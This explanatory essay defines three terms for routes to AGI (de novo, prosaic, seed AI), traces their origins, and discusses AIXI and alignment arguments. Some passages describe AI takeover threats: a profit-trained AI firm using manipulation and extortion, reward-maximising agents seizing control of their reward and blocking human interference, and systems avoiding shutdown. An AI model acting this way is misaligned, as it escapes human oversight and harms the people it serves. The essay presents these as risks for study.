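# De novo AGI, prosaic AGI and seed AI: three terms for routes to advanced AI

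## What do the three terms mean, and where do they come from?

De novo AGI, prosaic AGI and seed AI are terms for three ways people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. De novo AGI is built from the ground up, for example by a team that devises algorithms for reasoning, without a brain to copy from, and writes them into a program that reaches human level. Prosaic AGI is built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. For example, a company might train the successor to a chatbot in much the same way as before, but with a thousand times the computing power, and find that it can do most of what people can. Seed AI is an initial AI designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. A simple case would be a mediocre programming system that starts by working on its own source code and produces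 a second version that is slightly better at programming.

All three terms describe how advanced AI comes about, not what the finished system can do. Two systems with the same abilities could have been developed by different routes.

### Some basics

AGI has no settled definition. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines it by performance, as AI that equals or beats people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all say they aim to build it. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), a collection edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, has a looser definition under which the system should also have some self-understanding and control over itself. A program that did every office job well but had no model of its own workings would meet the first definition but might not meet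 the second. Most later definitions define AGI by performance.

The leading AI systems today are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which a large model has many billions. Its ability to translate a sentence or fix a bug comes from training, not from rules that someone wrote. Developers start with random parameters, give the network the opening of a text, and compare its prediction of the next word with the actual one. They then calculate which small change to each parameter would have made the prediction more accurate, and adjust the parameters accordingly. After trillions of repetitions, the network predicts text well and has also learned a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning. This is usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which the network produces answers or actions and receives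 a score for each, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely.

Scaling means getting better performance by applying an existing method with more computing power, data or parameters. The usual measure of how far a developer has scaled is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and it counts work done, not speed. For language models a common rule of thumb is

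training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The arithmetic matters for policy because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Some rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which they apply to a model.

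Alignment is the work of making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. Training doesn't guarantee this. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and the score is only a proxy for what the developer wanted. Alignment is a concern in most of the writing where the three terms developed, though the writers disagreed about which kind of AI to worry about.

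### Where each term came from

Seed AI is the oldest of the three terms, and the idea behind it is older still. Computer scientists have dreamed of self-improving software since their field began (Yampolskiy, 2015). According to the Alignment Forum's *Seed AI* entry, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term. The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* in June 2001. Its glossary defines a seed AI as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement (Yudkowsky, 2001). Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement to an AI raises its ability to make the next one. The glossary entry refers readers to another Yudkowsky text of 2001, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, for the original definition.

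Yudkowsky originally intended the term "seed AI" for a proposal about design. Evolution produced the human brain without any intelligence to guide it, but a program that people build can help build itself as soon as it has some intelligence to contribute. Yudkowsky thought designers should plan for that from the start. One version of the wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site for AI and rationality, contrasts seed AI with IBM's question-answering program Watson and Cycorp's knowledge base Cyc, which improved only when people edited their code.

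In *Creating Friendly AI*, the same prospect became a reason for caution. An AI that could rewrite itself, add hardware and run on transistors far faster than neurons might pass the human level and keep improving, perhaps quickly. Yudkowsky therefore rejected any safety measure that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since the measure would fail once the AI outgrew that limit or belief. As a precaution for a self-improving AI too primitive to have reliable goals, the glossary describes a "controlled ascent" feature. It would save and suspend the program if its improvement suddenly accelerated.

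The term "seed AI" is now less common, but interest in the idea continues. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reports that startups and leading labs, including Google DeepMind, are interested in recursive self-improvement. However, Axios uses the phrase for models that keep learning after their training has finished, which is a looser notion than a program that redesigns itself.

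Alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term "prosaic AGI" in November 2016, in an argument about research priorities. It means AGI built without deep new insights, and "prosaic" has its everyday sense of plain or unremarkable. One objection to alignment research at the time was that nobody could do useful work before knowing what powerful AI would look like. Christiano replied that it might look like the machine learning of 2016 with more computing power and a lot of engineering. In that case, researchers already had a rough picture of the system they would need to align, but they couldn't count on its development to produce an insight that would make alignment easier. Christiano considered prosaic AGI a serious possibility worth preparing for, but did not predict that AGI would arrive that way.

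The term "de novo AGI" comes from a different debate of the 2010s, about whether to copy the brain. "De novo" is Latin for "anew". Whole brain emulation means running a detailed computer model of a particular person's scanned brain, so that the model thinks roughly as that person did. Neuromorphic AGI borrows key features of the brain's architecture without copying any particular brain. People comparing the safety of these two approaches also needed a name for AGI designed without either, which Eth (2017) called de novo AGI in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*.

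Eth started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which ranks neuromorphic AGI as the most dangerous of the three. It would be messier than a program written from scratch, which makes it harder to give it chosen values, and it would lack the compassion that an emulated person might have. Bostrom and Eth disagreed about what should come first. Bostrom leaned towards de novo AGI. He argued that it will end up the most powerful kind because the brain doesn't limit its design, and that humanity will have to survive its arrival at some point. Developing emulation first would only add an earlier transition with its own risks. Eth answered that the earlier transition could make the later one safer. Emulated people could think much faster than biological ones, and society could choose whom to upload based on ability and character. They could then work on aligning de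 novo AGI before anyone switched it on.

Eth acknowledged a weakness in that argument: much of the research that leads towards emulation also leads towards neuromorphic AGI, the outcome both writers most wanted to avoid. Eth therefore favoured one technology in particular, neural probes small enough to record activity inside living cells, arguing that emulation probably requires them. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and the leading systems of 2026 are instead neural networks trained on data.

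Nobody designed the three terms as a set, and each had a different opposite. Yudkowsky contrasted seed AI with a program that only people improve, Christiano contrasted prosaic AGI with AGI that requires a new understanding of intelligence, and Eth contrasted de novo AGI with AGI modelled on the brain.

### Maas's catalogue of 2023

The three terms appear together in Matthijs Maas's literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorted them into four groups.

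The first group defines advanced AI by what kind of system it is. It includes AGI, "superintelligence" and "foundation model", a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The second group defines advanced AI by the route to building it, and includes de novo AGI, prosaic AGI and seed AI. The third defines it by its impact on society. An example is "transformative AI", which one definition describes as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The fourth covers critical capabilities, which are things a system can do that would matter greatly whatever its design, such as carrying out AI research autonomously or copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Maas puts seed AI in the second group but places "intelligence explosion", the runaway growth in ability that Yudkowsky feared from a seed AI, in the fourth.

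The groups sort definitions more than words, so the same word can appear in two groups. For example, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), written for that year's AI Safety Summit, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It adds that these were mainly large language models at the time but might later be based on another technology. Maas puts this definition under capabilities. Under routes, Maas lists two definitions of a frontier model based on training compute, with thresholds of 10^26 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model in the calculation above would meet the second threshold but fall well short of the first.

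Goertzel and Pennachin distinguished four approaches to AGI, and William Hannas and colleagues later extended the list to five. Maas then divided the routes more finely, into eleven. The three routes covered in this report are in bold in the table.

| Route | How the AI would come about | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| **First-principles** | New fundamental insights in computer science, mathematics or software | **De novo AGI** |
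| **Scaling** | Existing methods with more computing power or data | **Prosaic AGI**; frontier model (by compute threshold) |
| Evolutionary | Competing algorithms that imitate natural selection | AGI from evolution |
| Reward-based | Reinforcement learning with simple rewards in rich environments | AGI from powerful reinforcement learning agents; powerful deep learning models |
| **Bootstrapping** | A minimally intelligent core that goes on to improve itself | **Seed AI** |
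| Neuro-inspired | Designs that borrow from the brain | NeuroAI; brain-like AGI; neuromorphic AGI |
| Neuro-emulated | Fine-grained digital simulation of a brain | Whole brain emulation |
| Neuro-integrationist | A merger of human and digital cognition | Brain-computer interface |
| Embodiment | A robot body through which the system learns from the world | Embodied agent |
| Modular cognitive architecture | Separately tested modules for perception, reasoning and so on, joined together | No single clear term |
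| Hybrid | Neural networks combined with other approaches, such as symbolic AI | Hybrid AI |

Maas lists de novo AGI under new fundamental insights, while Eth had noted that people often picture it as an extension of existing machine learning. The two disagree about how much novelty "from the ground up" requires.

Maas warns that researchers have long disagreed about whether many of these routes would work at all, and that including a route in the table does not mean it is promising. The routes are also not mutually exclusive, so a single system could belong in more than one row. Many labs combine elements of several routes. The review describes DeepMind, for example, as pursuing both scaling and brain-inspired methods.

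Scaling and reinforcement learning are well known in machine learning, and brain-inspired approaches are known to some extent, but Maas notes that the term "seed AI" may be very obscure to mainstream researchers. It was more prominent in early writing on governing advanced AI, much of which assumed that such systems would come from first principles, bootstrapping or brain emulation. Maas found that by 2023 much of that work had turned to systems built by scaling, as the leading labs put their money and effort into that approach.

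## What counts as de novo AGI?

Suppose a company trains a very large neural network, without copying a brain or discovering a new theory of intelligence, and finds that it matches people across most cognitive tasks. The network is de novo AGI if the term covers any AGI that isn't copied from a brain, but not if the term requires a new theory of intelligence.

Eth contrasted de novo AGI with AGI modelled on the brain, and counts any AGI that isn't copied from the brain as de novo. Extended machine learning would qualify, as would an abstract goal-maximising agent such as AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner and planner. The company has therefore built de novo AGI in Eth's broad sense. Maas quotes Eth's phrase "AGI built from the ground up" in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, but lists de novo AGI among the routes that start from new fundamental insights. This narrower definition excludes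 the company's system, which would probably be prosaic AGI instead.

The requirement for new insight comes from Maas's heading, not from the definition listed under it. The quoted phrase "from the ground up" describes where a design starts, not how original it has to be, and a house can be built from the ground up using standard plans. Eth also thought that enough computing hardware and enough AI research, such as machine learning, would together suffice for de novo AGI, and warned that very powerful hardware might let someone "brute-force" an AGI without understanding it well.

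The two readings also differ on AI that mimics human cognition. Maas's heading can include such AI if it rests on a new insight. A program built on a new theory of how the cortex learns could qualify, whereas Eth would probably call it neuromorphic.

The term is ambiguous partly because Eth describes de novo AGI as the result of programmers conceiving "algorithms that yield intelligence", and a neural network involves algorithms at two levels. People write the training procedure, but nobody writes the procedure the finished network uses to translate a sentence. If devising the training procedure is enough, a sufficiently capable trained network is de novo AGI, but if people have to devise the thinking itself, it is not.

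### Uses before and after Eth

The phrase is older than Eth's paper. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm set aside AI based on the human mind, such as an emulation. They note that Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had called the remaining kind "de novo AI", and that the philosopher David Chalmers had called it "non-human-based AI" in 2010. As Chalmers's label makes clear, "de novo" originally excluded only AI based on a human template. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) similarly contrasts whole brain emulation with "AI of novel design".

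Some of these writers cared whether people would understand what they had built, but used other terms for this. The *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, an early version of Muehlhauser and Salamon's work, distinguishes transparent AI, whose code programmers write explicitly and largely understand, from opaque AI, which might be a messy collection of modules that different teams wrote for different purposes. Today's language models are also opaque in this sense, but because training, rather than a team of programmers, produced most of what is inside them.

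De novo AGI probably became associated with new insight through the comparison with emulation. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom wrote that emulation would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. Someone with a good enough scanner and computer could copy a brain without knowing why it works. By comparison, building AI without copying a brain seems to require people to work out intelligence for themselves. That was a reasonable forecast in 2014, but it isn't part of the term's meaning.

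The phrase seems to be rare in writing from 2025 and 2026, though recent papers still draw the distinctions behind it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes emulation as an alternative pathway that does not depend on advances in machine learning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists "AI paradigm shifts" as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling, large collectives of AI agents and recursive improvement. A paradigm shift is close to what Maas's heading describes.

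### Eth's argument about safety

Eth wanted to know which kind of AGI would be safest to build first. Eth compared possible AGIs by how closely they resemble a human brain, with de novo AGI at one end, emulation at the other and neuromorphic AGI in between. Eth thought this resemblance affects safety in two ways. More brain-like systems are messier, which makes it harder for designers to give them chosen values, so safety steadily falls. But a system that resembles a brain very closely also inherits human values such as compassion, so safety rises steeply near the emulation end. Together, these effects give a J-shaped curve in which de novo AGI is moderately safe, neuromorphic AGI is the least safe and emulation is the safest.

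The curve is not based on data, and its shape depends on how late the inherited values appear. If borrowing a few features of the brain were enough to produce some compassion, the dip in the middle would be shallow or might not exist.

Bostrom would rather face de novo AGI first, without an earlier transition to emulation, and one can write the disagreement with Eth as an inequality. Let *d* be the chance of catastrophe if ordinary humans build de novo AGI, *e* the chance of catastrophe from the arrival of emulation, and *d′* the chance of catastrophe if emulated people later build de novo AGI. Emulation first is the safer order if

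(1 − e) × (1 − d′) > 1 − d.

Eth gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. If *d* is 30%, *e* is 5% and *d′* is 20%, the left side is 0.76 and the right side is 0.70, so emulation should come first. If emulated people would do only slightly better than ordinary ones, with *d′* at 28%, the left side drops to about 0.68 and Bostrom's order is better. The extra transition is therefore worth its risk only if it makes the later transition much safer.

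Eth had several reasons to think *e* is small. Brains tolerate small errors, so a slightly faulty emulation might still behave normally. Psychologists and psychiatrists can already look for antisocial tendencies in a human mind. The world also held seven billion human-level minds at the time, and none had taken it over. Because the brain is messy, an emulation would find it hard to improve itself quickly. If something went wrong, people would probably have time to stop it.

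The evidence about *d′* is more mixed. Eth drew on *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson predicts a society where emulated workers do nearly all the work. Hanson expects them to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, which should help with alignment. But employers would copy the most profitable workers, who might not be the most ethical. Fierce competition might also push firms to race towards de novo AGI and skimp on safeguards.

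The inequality also leaves out the possibility that a project aiming for emulation produces neuromorphic AGI on the way. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that emulation work would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before emulation succeeded. With the first set of invented numbers, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if neuromorphic AGI comes first, aiming for emulation stops being worthwhile once the chance of such a spillover passes about 23%. Eth worked out what each route requires to see which research would favour emulation.

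| Route | Hardware | Knowledge | Special tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo AGI | Enough to run the algorithms | AI research | None |
| Neuromorphic AGI | Enough to run the algorithms | A conceptual grasp of how the brain processes information | Nanoscale neural probes would help |
| Whole brain emulation | Presumably more, to simulate many details of the brain | Detailed knowledge of brain function | Nanoscale neural probes, in Eth's view |

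The inputs to de novo AGI reinforce each other. Faster computers let researchers test more algorithms, and better algorithms help engineers design faster chips. Emulation would benefit from faster computers too, and Eth expected nanoscale probes to advance neuroscience, which would in turn help researchers design better probes. Nobody had developed such probes when Eth wrote. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed emulating a brain without such probes, using many automated electron microscopes to map the structure of a dead brain and laboratory experiments on neurons to supply the rest. Eth doubted that this would capture enough, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and depends on some 200 less common signalling chemicals as well as the ten or so common ones.

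Better probes would help neuromorphic AGI as well, and would give it an advantage over de novo AGI. Eth thought they could still lower the chance of neuromorphic AGI coming first. Neuromorphic AGI and emulation rely on similar science and would probably arrive close together, so a modest speedup could change which comes first. De novo AGI relies on different science and might arrive much earlier or much later, in which case the same speedup would not change the order.

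### Premises that have aged badly

Eth thought de novo AGI would be hard to align partly because someone would have to specify values such as fairness and happiness in terms a machine could use. Muehlhauser and Helm had argued this at length. They imagined an enormously powerful genie that enforces whatever moral principles people give it, exactly as stated. A genie told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds repeating a single pleasant experience. One told to minimise human suffering might painlessly kill everyone. Muehlhauser and Helm were describing a machine with an explicit formula for how good each state of the world is, and they explicitly excluded the reinforcement learning agents of their day.

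Developers instead train the leading systems on huge amounts of human writing, and the systems pick up what people mean by fairness without anyone defining it. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer moral dilemmas well enough that some people saw this as good news for alignment. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disagreed in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Soares argued that a convincing answer mostly shows that a model can predict what people would say or want to hear, and reveals little about what it would pursue. Describing human values to a machine has turned out to be much easier than Eth expected, but by Soares's argument, getting the machine to act on them is a separate problem.

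Eth anticipated part of this in the 2017 paper, which mentions proposals for AI to learn values by watching people and receiving feedback from them. Eth worried that people could not supply enough feedback, but thought that emulations running a thousand times faster could.

A deeper problem with the J-curve is that it puts de novo AGI at the tidy end of the range. That made sense for a program that people write and understand, but not for a trained network. Soares expects that anyone who could see in detail how a language model computes its answers would find a horrifying mess of coincidences and hacks. Such a network is messy and has absorbed a great deal about human values from text, even though it doesn't copy a brain. Resemblance to the brain was supposed to predict these two traits, but it doesn't for the leading systems of 2026.

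Timing is also a problem for Eth's view that emulation should come first. Eth wrote that very little AI research aimed explicitly at AGI. By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, many of the largest AI organisations had made human-level AGI a concrete target for the next decade. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave emulation a roughly 50% chance of success by 2064, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Even if Eth is right, it would make little practical difference if emulation is decades behind.

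### AIXI, a design from theory alone

The machine that these writers worried about resembles AIXI more than it resembles a language model. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a definition of the best possible agent in an unknown environment. It is the clearest example of de novo AGI in the narrow sense, because the theory accounts for every part of its behaviour.

At each step *i*, up to a final step *m*, the agent takes an action aᵢ, and the environment then returns an observation oᵢ and a numerical reward rᵢ. The agent aims to collect as much total reward as it can. It starts with no information about the environment except that some computer program could be generating it.

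AIXI considers every such program at once and gives shorter ones more weight. The total weight behind a possible history of observations and rewards, given the agent's actions, is

M(o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ | a₁ … aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Here *q* is a program, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program. The sum Σ runs over all programs for which U(q, a₁ … aₘ) = o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ, that is, those that would produce exactly this history in response to these actions. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, which is a precise form of the advice to prefer simple explanations.

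At the current step *k*, AIXI then chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × M(o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ | a₁ … aₘ).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The right-hand end adds up the rewards in one complete possible future, from now until the end, and multiplies the total by that future's weight. Each Σ adds up the results over everything the environment might return at that step. Each "max" represents the assumption that the agent will pick its best action at that step. The "arg max" at the front selects the action that starts the best plan.

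Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen so far, one of 10 bits and one of 13 bits. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the longer one. The shorter program gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, while the longer one gives 0 for left and 5 for right. Left scores 8 × 1 = 8 and right scores 1 × 5 = 5, so AIXI goes left. If the longer program gave a reward of 10 for going right, right would score 10 and AIXI would go right instead.

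Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed a measure of intelligence that fits this agent closely. They score an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, with simple ones counting most. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, state that AIXI is the most intelligent agent by this definition. That is less surprising than it sounds, because AIXI chooses its actions to maximise essentially the same weighted average. The standard also depends on the choice of *U*. On an odd enough computer, a bizarre program can be very short, and AIXI would then take it very seriously.

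Nobody can run AIXI, because calculating *M* would require knowing which of infinitely many programs produce a given history. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish. Running more programs for longer gives better estimates of *M*, but one never learns how far off they are. Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. Each decision still takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, and for *l* = 100, 2^l is about 10^30.

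AIXI also leaves out constraints that any real machine would face. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that in this kind of model the agent stands outside its environment, so its computation isn't represented as a physical process that uses limited resources. A real AI runs on a computer that someone can unplug. Everitt and colleagues note that probability theory, on which AIXI relies, assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent could never be unsure about the 50th digit of π, whereas a real one has to decide how to bet on the digit before calculating it.

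Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, call this theory of universal AI a well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence, but the theory gives no practical way to reach that endpoint.

### Should people understand a mind before they build it?

MIRI's research agenda on the foundations of agents, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out in 2014, tried to fill some of these gaps. Its main subjects included decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty. It had some success. Everitt and colleagues describe a theory by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues of how an agent can hold sensible beliefs about mathematical claims it has not yet worked out. The theory also avoids obstacles, related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that arise when an agent reasons about improved versions of itself.

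The main argument for this kind of work is safety. Soares argues that training gives a system goals that happened to go along with the reward, rather than the goals its developers reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up with other preferences, such as a taste for frozen ice cream. Testing may not reveal the mismatch. Soares compares it to trying out a future dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town, where the neighbours can still beat him up. Good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Someone would need a sound theory of how he thinks to predict the difference rather than guess at it.

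Soares recommends stopping rather than pressing on to build de novo AGI from theory. Understanding how a system works would also show people how to make it more capable, and Soares expects the gains in capability to come first. Soares would instead look for other routes to a good future, such as uploading human minds, with a science of AI as a backup. Eth also preferred emulating human minds first, but for a different reason.

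An obvious reply is that AI has advanced without the theory. Poggio (2026), in *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, writes that deep learning works astonishingly well but that we still lack a fundamental understanding of why. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation required to match a leading image classifier of 2012 has since fallen by a factor of about three each year, and that such gains come largely from many small changes. Soares agrees that AI can advance quickly without the theory, and expects the fastest path to more powerful systems to keep revealing little about how they work.

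A commenter on Soares's post goes further and finds it odd to call AI less scientific now that there are working systems to study. The commenter's example is the Wright brothers, who started from published aerodynamics, found that much of it was wrong, and built their own database. They solved the problem of control once they had a glider good enough to practise on. Poggio's project also studies systems that already work, treating deep learning as a natural phenomenon and looking for the principles behind it.

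I think the reply is right about how people make AI more capable, and it counts heavily against the old assumption that building AGI without copying a brain would require a theory of intelligence. It answers the worry about safety less well, because the Wrights could crash a glider and try again, while Soares's argument concerns the first system powerful enough for a failure to be irreversible.

Soares also offers a test for that understanding. Researchers who had it could write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks could do before, and could predict a system's strange failures before seeing them. Anyone who wants to build de novo AGI in the narrow sense would need that understanding first.

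## What does prosaic AGI assume?

Prosaic AGI is AGI that people could build without understanding intelligence any better than they do now. Christiano described it in two ways in 2016. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* quotes the first, in which building it would reveal no "fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence" and turn up no "unknown unknowns".

These are separate conditions. The first is that the builders need no discovery that changes how people think about minds. The second is that they run into no unknown unknowns. Choosing between ten network designs is a known unknown, because the team can list the options, whereas finding out halfway through that the system must sleep in order to learn is an unknown unknown. A project can meet one condition and fail the other, and language models come close to an example. Predicting the next word was an old exercise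 by 2016, and making the networks larger took no new theory of intelligence, but few people expected such a model to pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt.

In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas quotes the second description, in which prosaic AGI "can replicate human behavior" but involves no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. This description adds a standard of ability, and it focuses on what people need to know before building the system rather than what they learn by building it. Maas puts the term under the heading "scaling," which is narrower than what Christiano had in mind. A company could build prosaic AGI without scaling anything if it combined known methods in a clever way and used no more computing power than its rivals.

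The second description is about behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether the system understands anything. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that neural networks cannot become AGI at any scale because they lack the structure that genuine understanding requires. Bui draws partly on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating symbols so well that people outside the room take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle grants that the behaviour is convincing, so even if he is right about understanding, a system like the man in the room could still be prosaic AGI and could still lobby a government or break into a bank.

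### Why Christiano thought it deserved attention

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with programs written by people trying to work out how to think. He also thought that someone forced in 1990 to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have given the same group of methods a 10–20% chance.

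Christiano expected developers to train a superhuman prosaic system by reinforcement learning, since taking other methods past the human level seemed to require new ideas. Reinforcement learning needs a score that a computer can calculate, and profit is easy to calculate. He therefore imagined an organisation run by software, without human managers, and trained to maximise profit. It might start by making cheaper widgets than human firms do. A more capable version might also profit from influencing policy, manipulation and extortion.

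At first this doesn't have to go badly. The shareholders can collect the value as long as they control the hardware and the reward signal. While the law can still restrain such organisations, they probably benefit humanity even if they reinvest all their profits. The danger comes when the organisations are much more powerful than their owners and the police. The shareholders presumably want things besides profit, such as a decent society to live in, and nobody knew how to turn those wishes into a score.

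The example doesn't require software that wants profit. Christiano later agreed with a critic that reinforcement learning need not produce a system that tries to get reward, only one that gets a lot of it in situations like those it trained on. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, argues for the stronger claim that training an agent to maximise its long-term reward gives it an incentive to take complete control of that reward if it can do so confidently, which means stopping people from interfering.

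Developers could respond by limiting what such systems are able or allowed to do. Christiano thought this would probably work, but saw a significant risk that it wouldn't. A firm that drops the limits gains an advantage, so a few defectors might overtake a cautious majority. Cohen's remedies include pessimism (the agent assumes the worst about unfamiliar actions), imitation of humans, and myopia (the agent cares only about rewards in the near future). They have the same weakness, because all of them appear to make the system less capable. Cohen concludes that countries will need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

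Christiano accepted that alignment researchers might become several times more efficient once prosaic AGI exists, because its builders would know which approach worked and have a system to experiment on. But that only helps researchers who know how to proceed. In 2016 people could already write a training program that might become superhuman with enough computing power and a lot of tuning, but they couldn't write a comparable program for alignment. Prosaic AGI by definition arrives without the kind of discovery that might provide one.

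Researchers have since made progress on this problem. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's answers and a second model learns from their choices how to score answers. RLHF gave developers an alternative to easily calculated scores like profit and made modern chatbots possible. It came from people who worked on alignment years before anything like AGI existed, which supports Christiano's advice to start early. But it hasn't solved the problem. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, from October 2026, Christiano calls RLHF extremely difficult to scale and expects it to break down at some point.

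Starting early also means working without knowing the details of the eventual system. Christiano put a limit on how much this can slow research. In the worst case, alignment research for one design is useless for every other. If the most likely design has probability *p*, a researcher who works on it has probability *p* of doing useful work, while one who knew the design in advance would be certain to do useful work. Knowing in advance therefore speeds up the research by a factor of at most 1/*p*. This factor is 2 for three possible designs at 50%, 30% and 20%, but 10 for ten equally likely designs, in which case waiting starts to look more sensible. Christiano thought there were few important possibilities, because the details most likely to matter are large-scale choices of architecture.

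The calculation shows why he needed to rule out unknown unknowns. If most of the probability belongs to designs that nobody has thought of, *p* is tiny for every design a researcher could work on, and 1/*p* is too large to be reassuring.

Christiano concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, even though its chance of happening may be only about 10%. This was partly because prosaic AGI is the kind most likely to come early, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work matters about ten times as much if AGI comes within 15 years as it does if AGI comes later. As a crude example, suppose prosaic AGI has a 10% chance and always comes early, while every other kind comes late. Prosaic AGI then has a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the rest have 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it deserves slightly more than half of the effort. This result depends on the factor of ten, which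 Christiano based on simple rules of thumb about diminishing returns. If early work matters only five times as much, prosaic AGI's share drops to about 36%.

### What counts as a new idea?

No authority decides whether an idea is "qualitatively new", and most inventions look like small steps in hindsight. But Christiano listed model architectures, optimisation strategies and auxiliary objectives among the details that people would learn while building prosaic AGI, so prosaic AGI can include new inventions of all these kinds.

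The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, a year after Christiano introduced the term "prosaic AGI". For each word in a text, a transformer calculates how relevant other words are, which is called attention, and mixes in information from the relevant ones. Earlier networks for text usually read one word after another, whereas a transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, which suits modern chips. Translation systems already used attention in 2016, but the transformer was built mostly out of it and dropped the word-by-word reading. This change was very consequential, but it counts as a detail on Christiano's list because it didn't depend on a new account of how intelligence works.

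Reinforcement learning on reasoning is an easier case. Developers give a language model problems with answers that a computer can check, let it write out its working, and reward the attempts that reach the right answer. In 2016, Christiano already expected reinforcement learning to produce superhuman prosaic systems, but language models were not yet good enough to produce correct attempts to reward.

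Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a similar view of the whole period. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei says that his basic model of scaling hasn't changed since 2017 and that the same seven things matter, including computing power, data, length of training and an objective that scales. Predicting text is one such objective, and rewards for correct answers can be another. Amodei's company has bet on this view. The list is also so general that a method can fit it and still contain a new idea. For example, a learning algorithm based on a startling discovery about the cortex would need computing power, data and an objective too.

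Christiano cared about novelty because of its effect on alignment, so a better test would count an idea as qualitatively new if it forces alignment researchers to start again or gives them an approach they could not have planned for. The transformer did neither. Training on reasoning is a less clear case. It made models write out long chains of working in ordinary language, which developers can read for signs of trouble, although the written working may not match what produced the answer. Training on reasoning may therefore have changed alignment research more than the transformer did, even though it was the less original invention.

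Whether an AGI counts as prosaic also depends on the date used to decide which methods already exist. Suppose that in 2027 someone invents a way for models to keep learning on the job, and in 2030 a company uses it to build AGI. That AGI needed a new idea as of 2026, but only existing methods as of 2029. A forecast of prosaic AGI therefore means little unless it includes the date by which the methods must exist.

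### Is it too early to work on AGI?

In *Conversation with Michael Littman*, Kaufman asked Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University, whether deep neural networks and reinforcement learning could lead to AGI without anyone learning something new about intelligence. Littman didn't think so. He saw deep conceptual problems still to solve, and working with deep learning had made him less impressed with it. When he tried to replicate results, he found they often depended on many settings being in just the right range.

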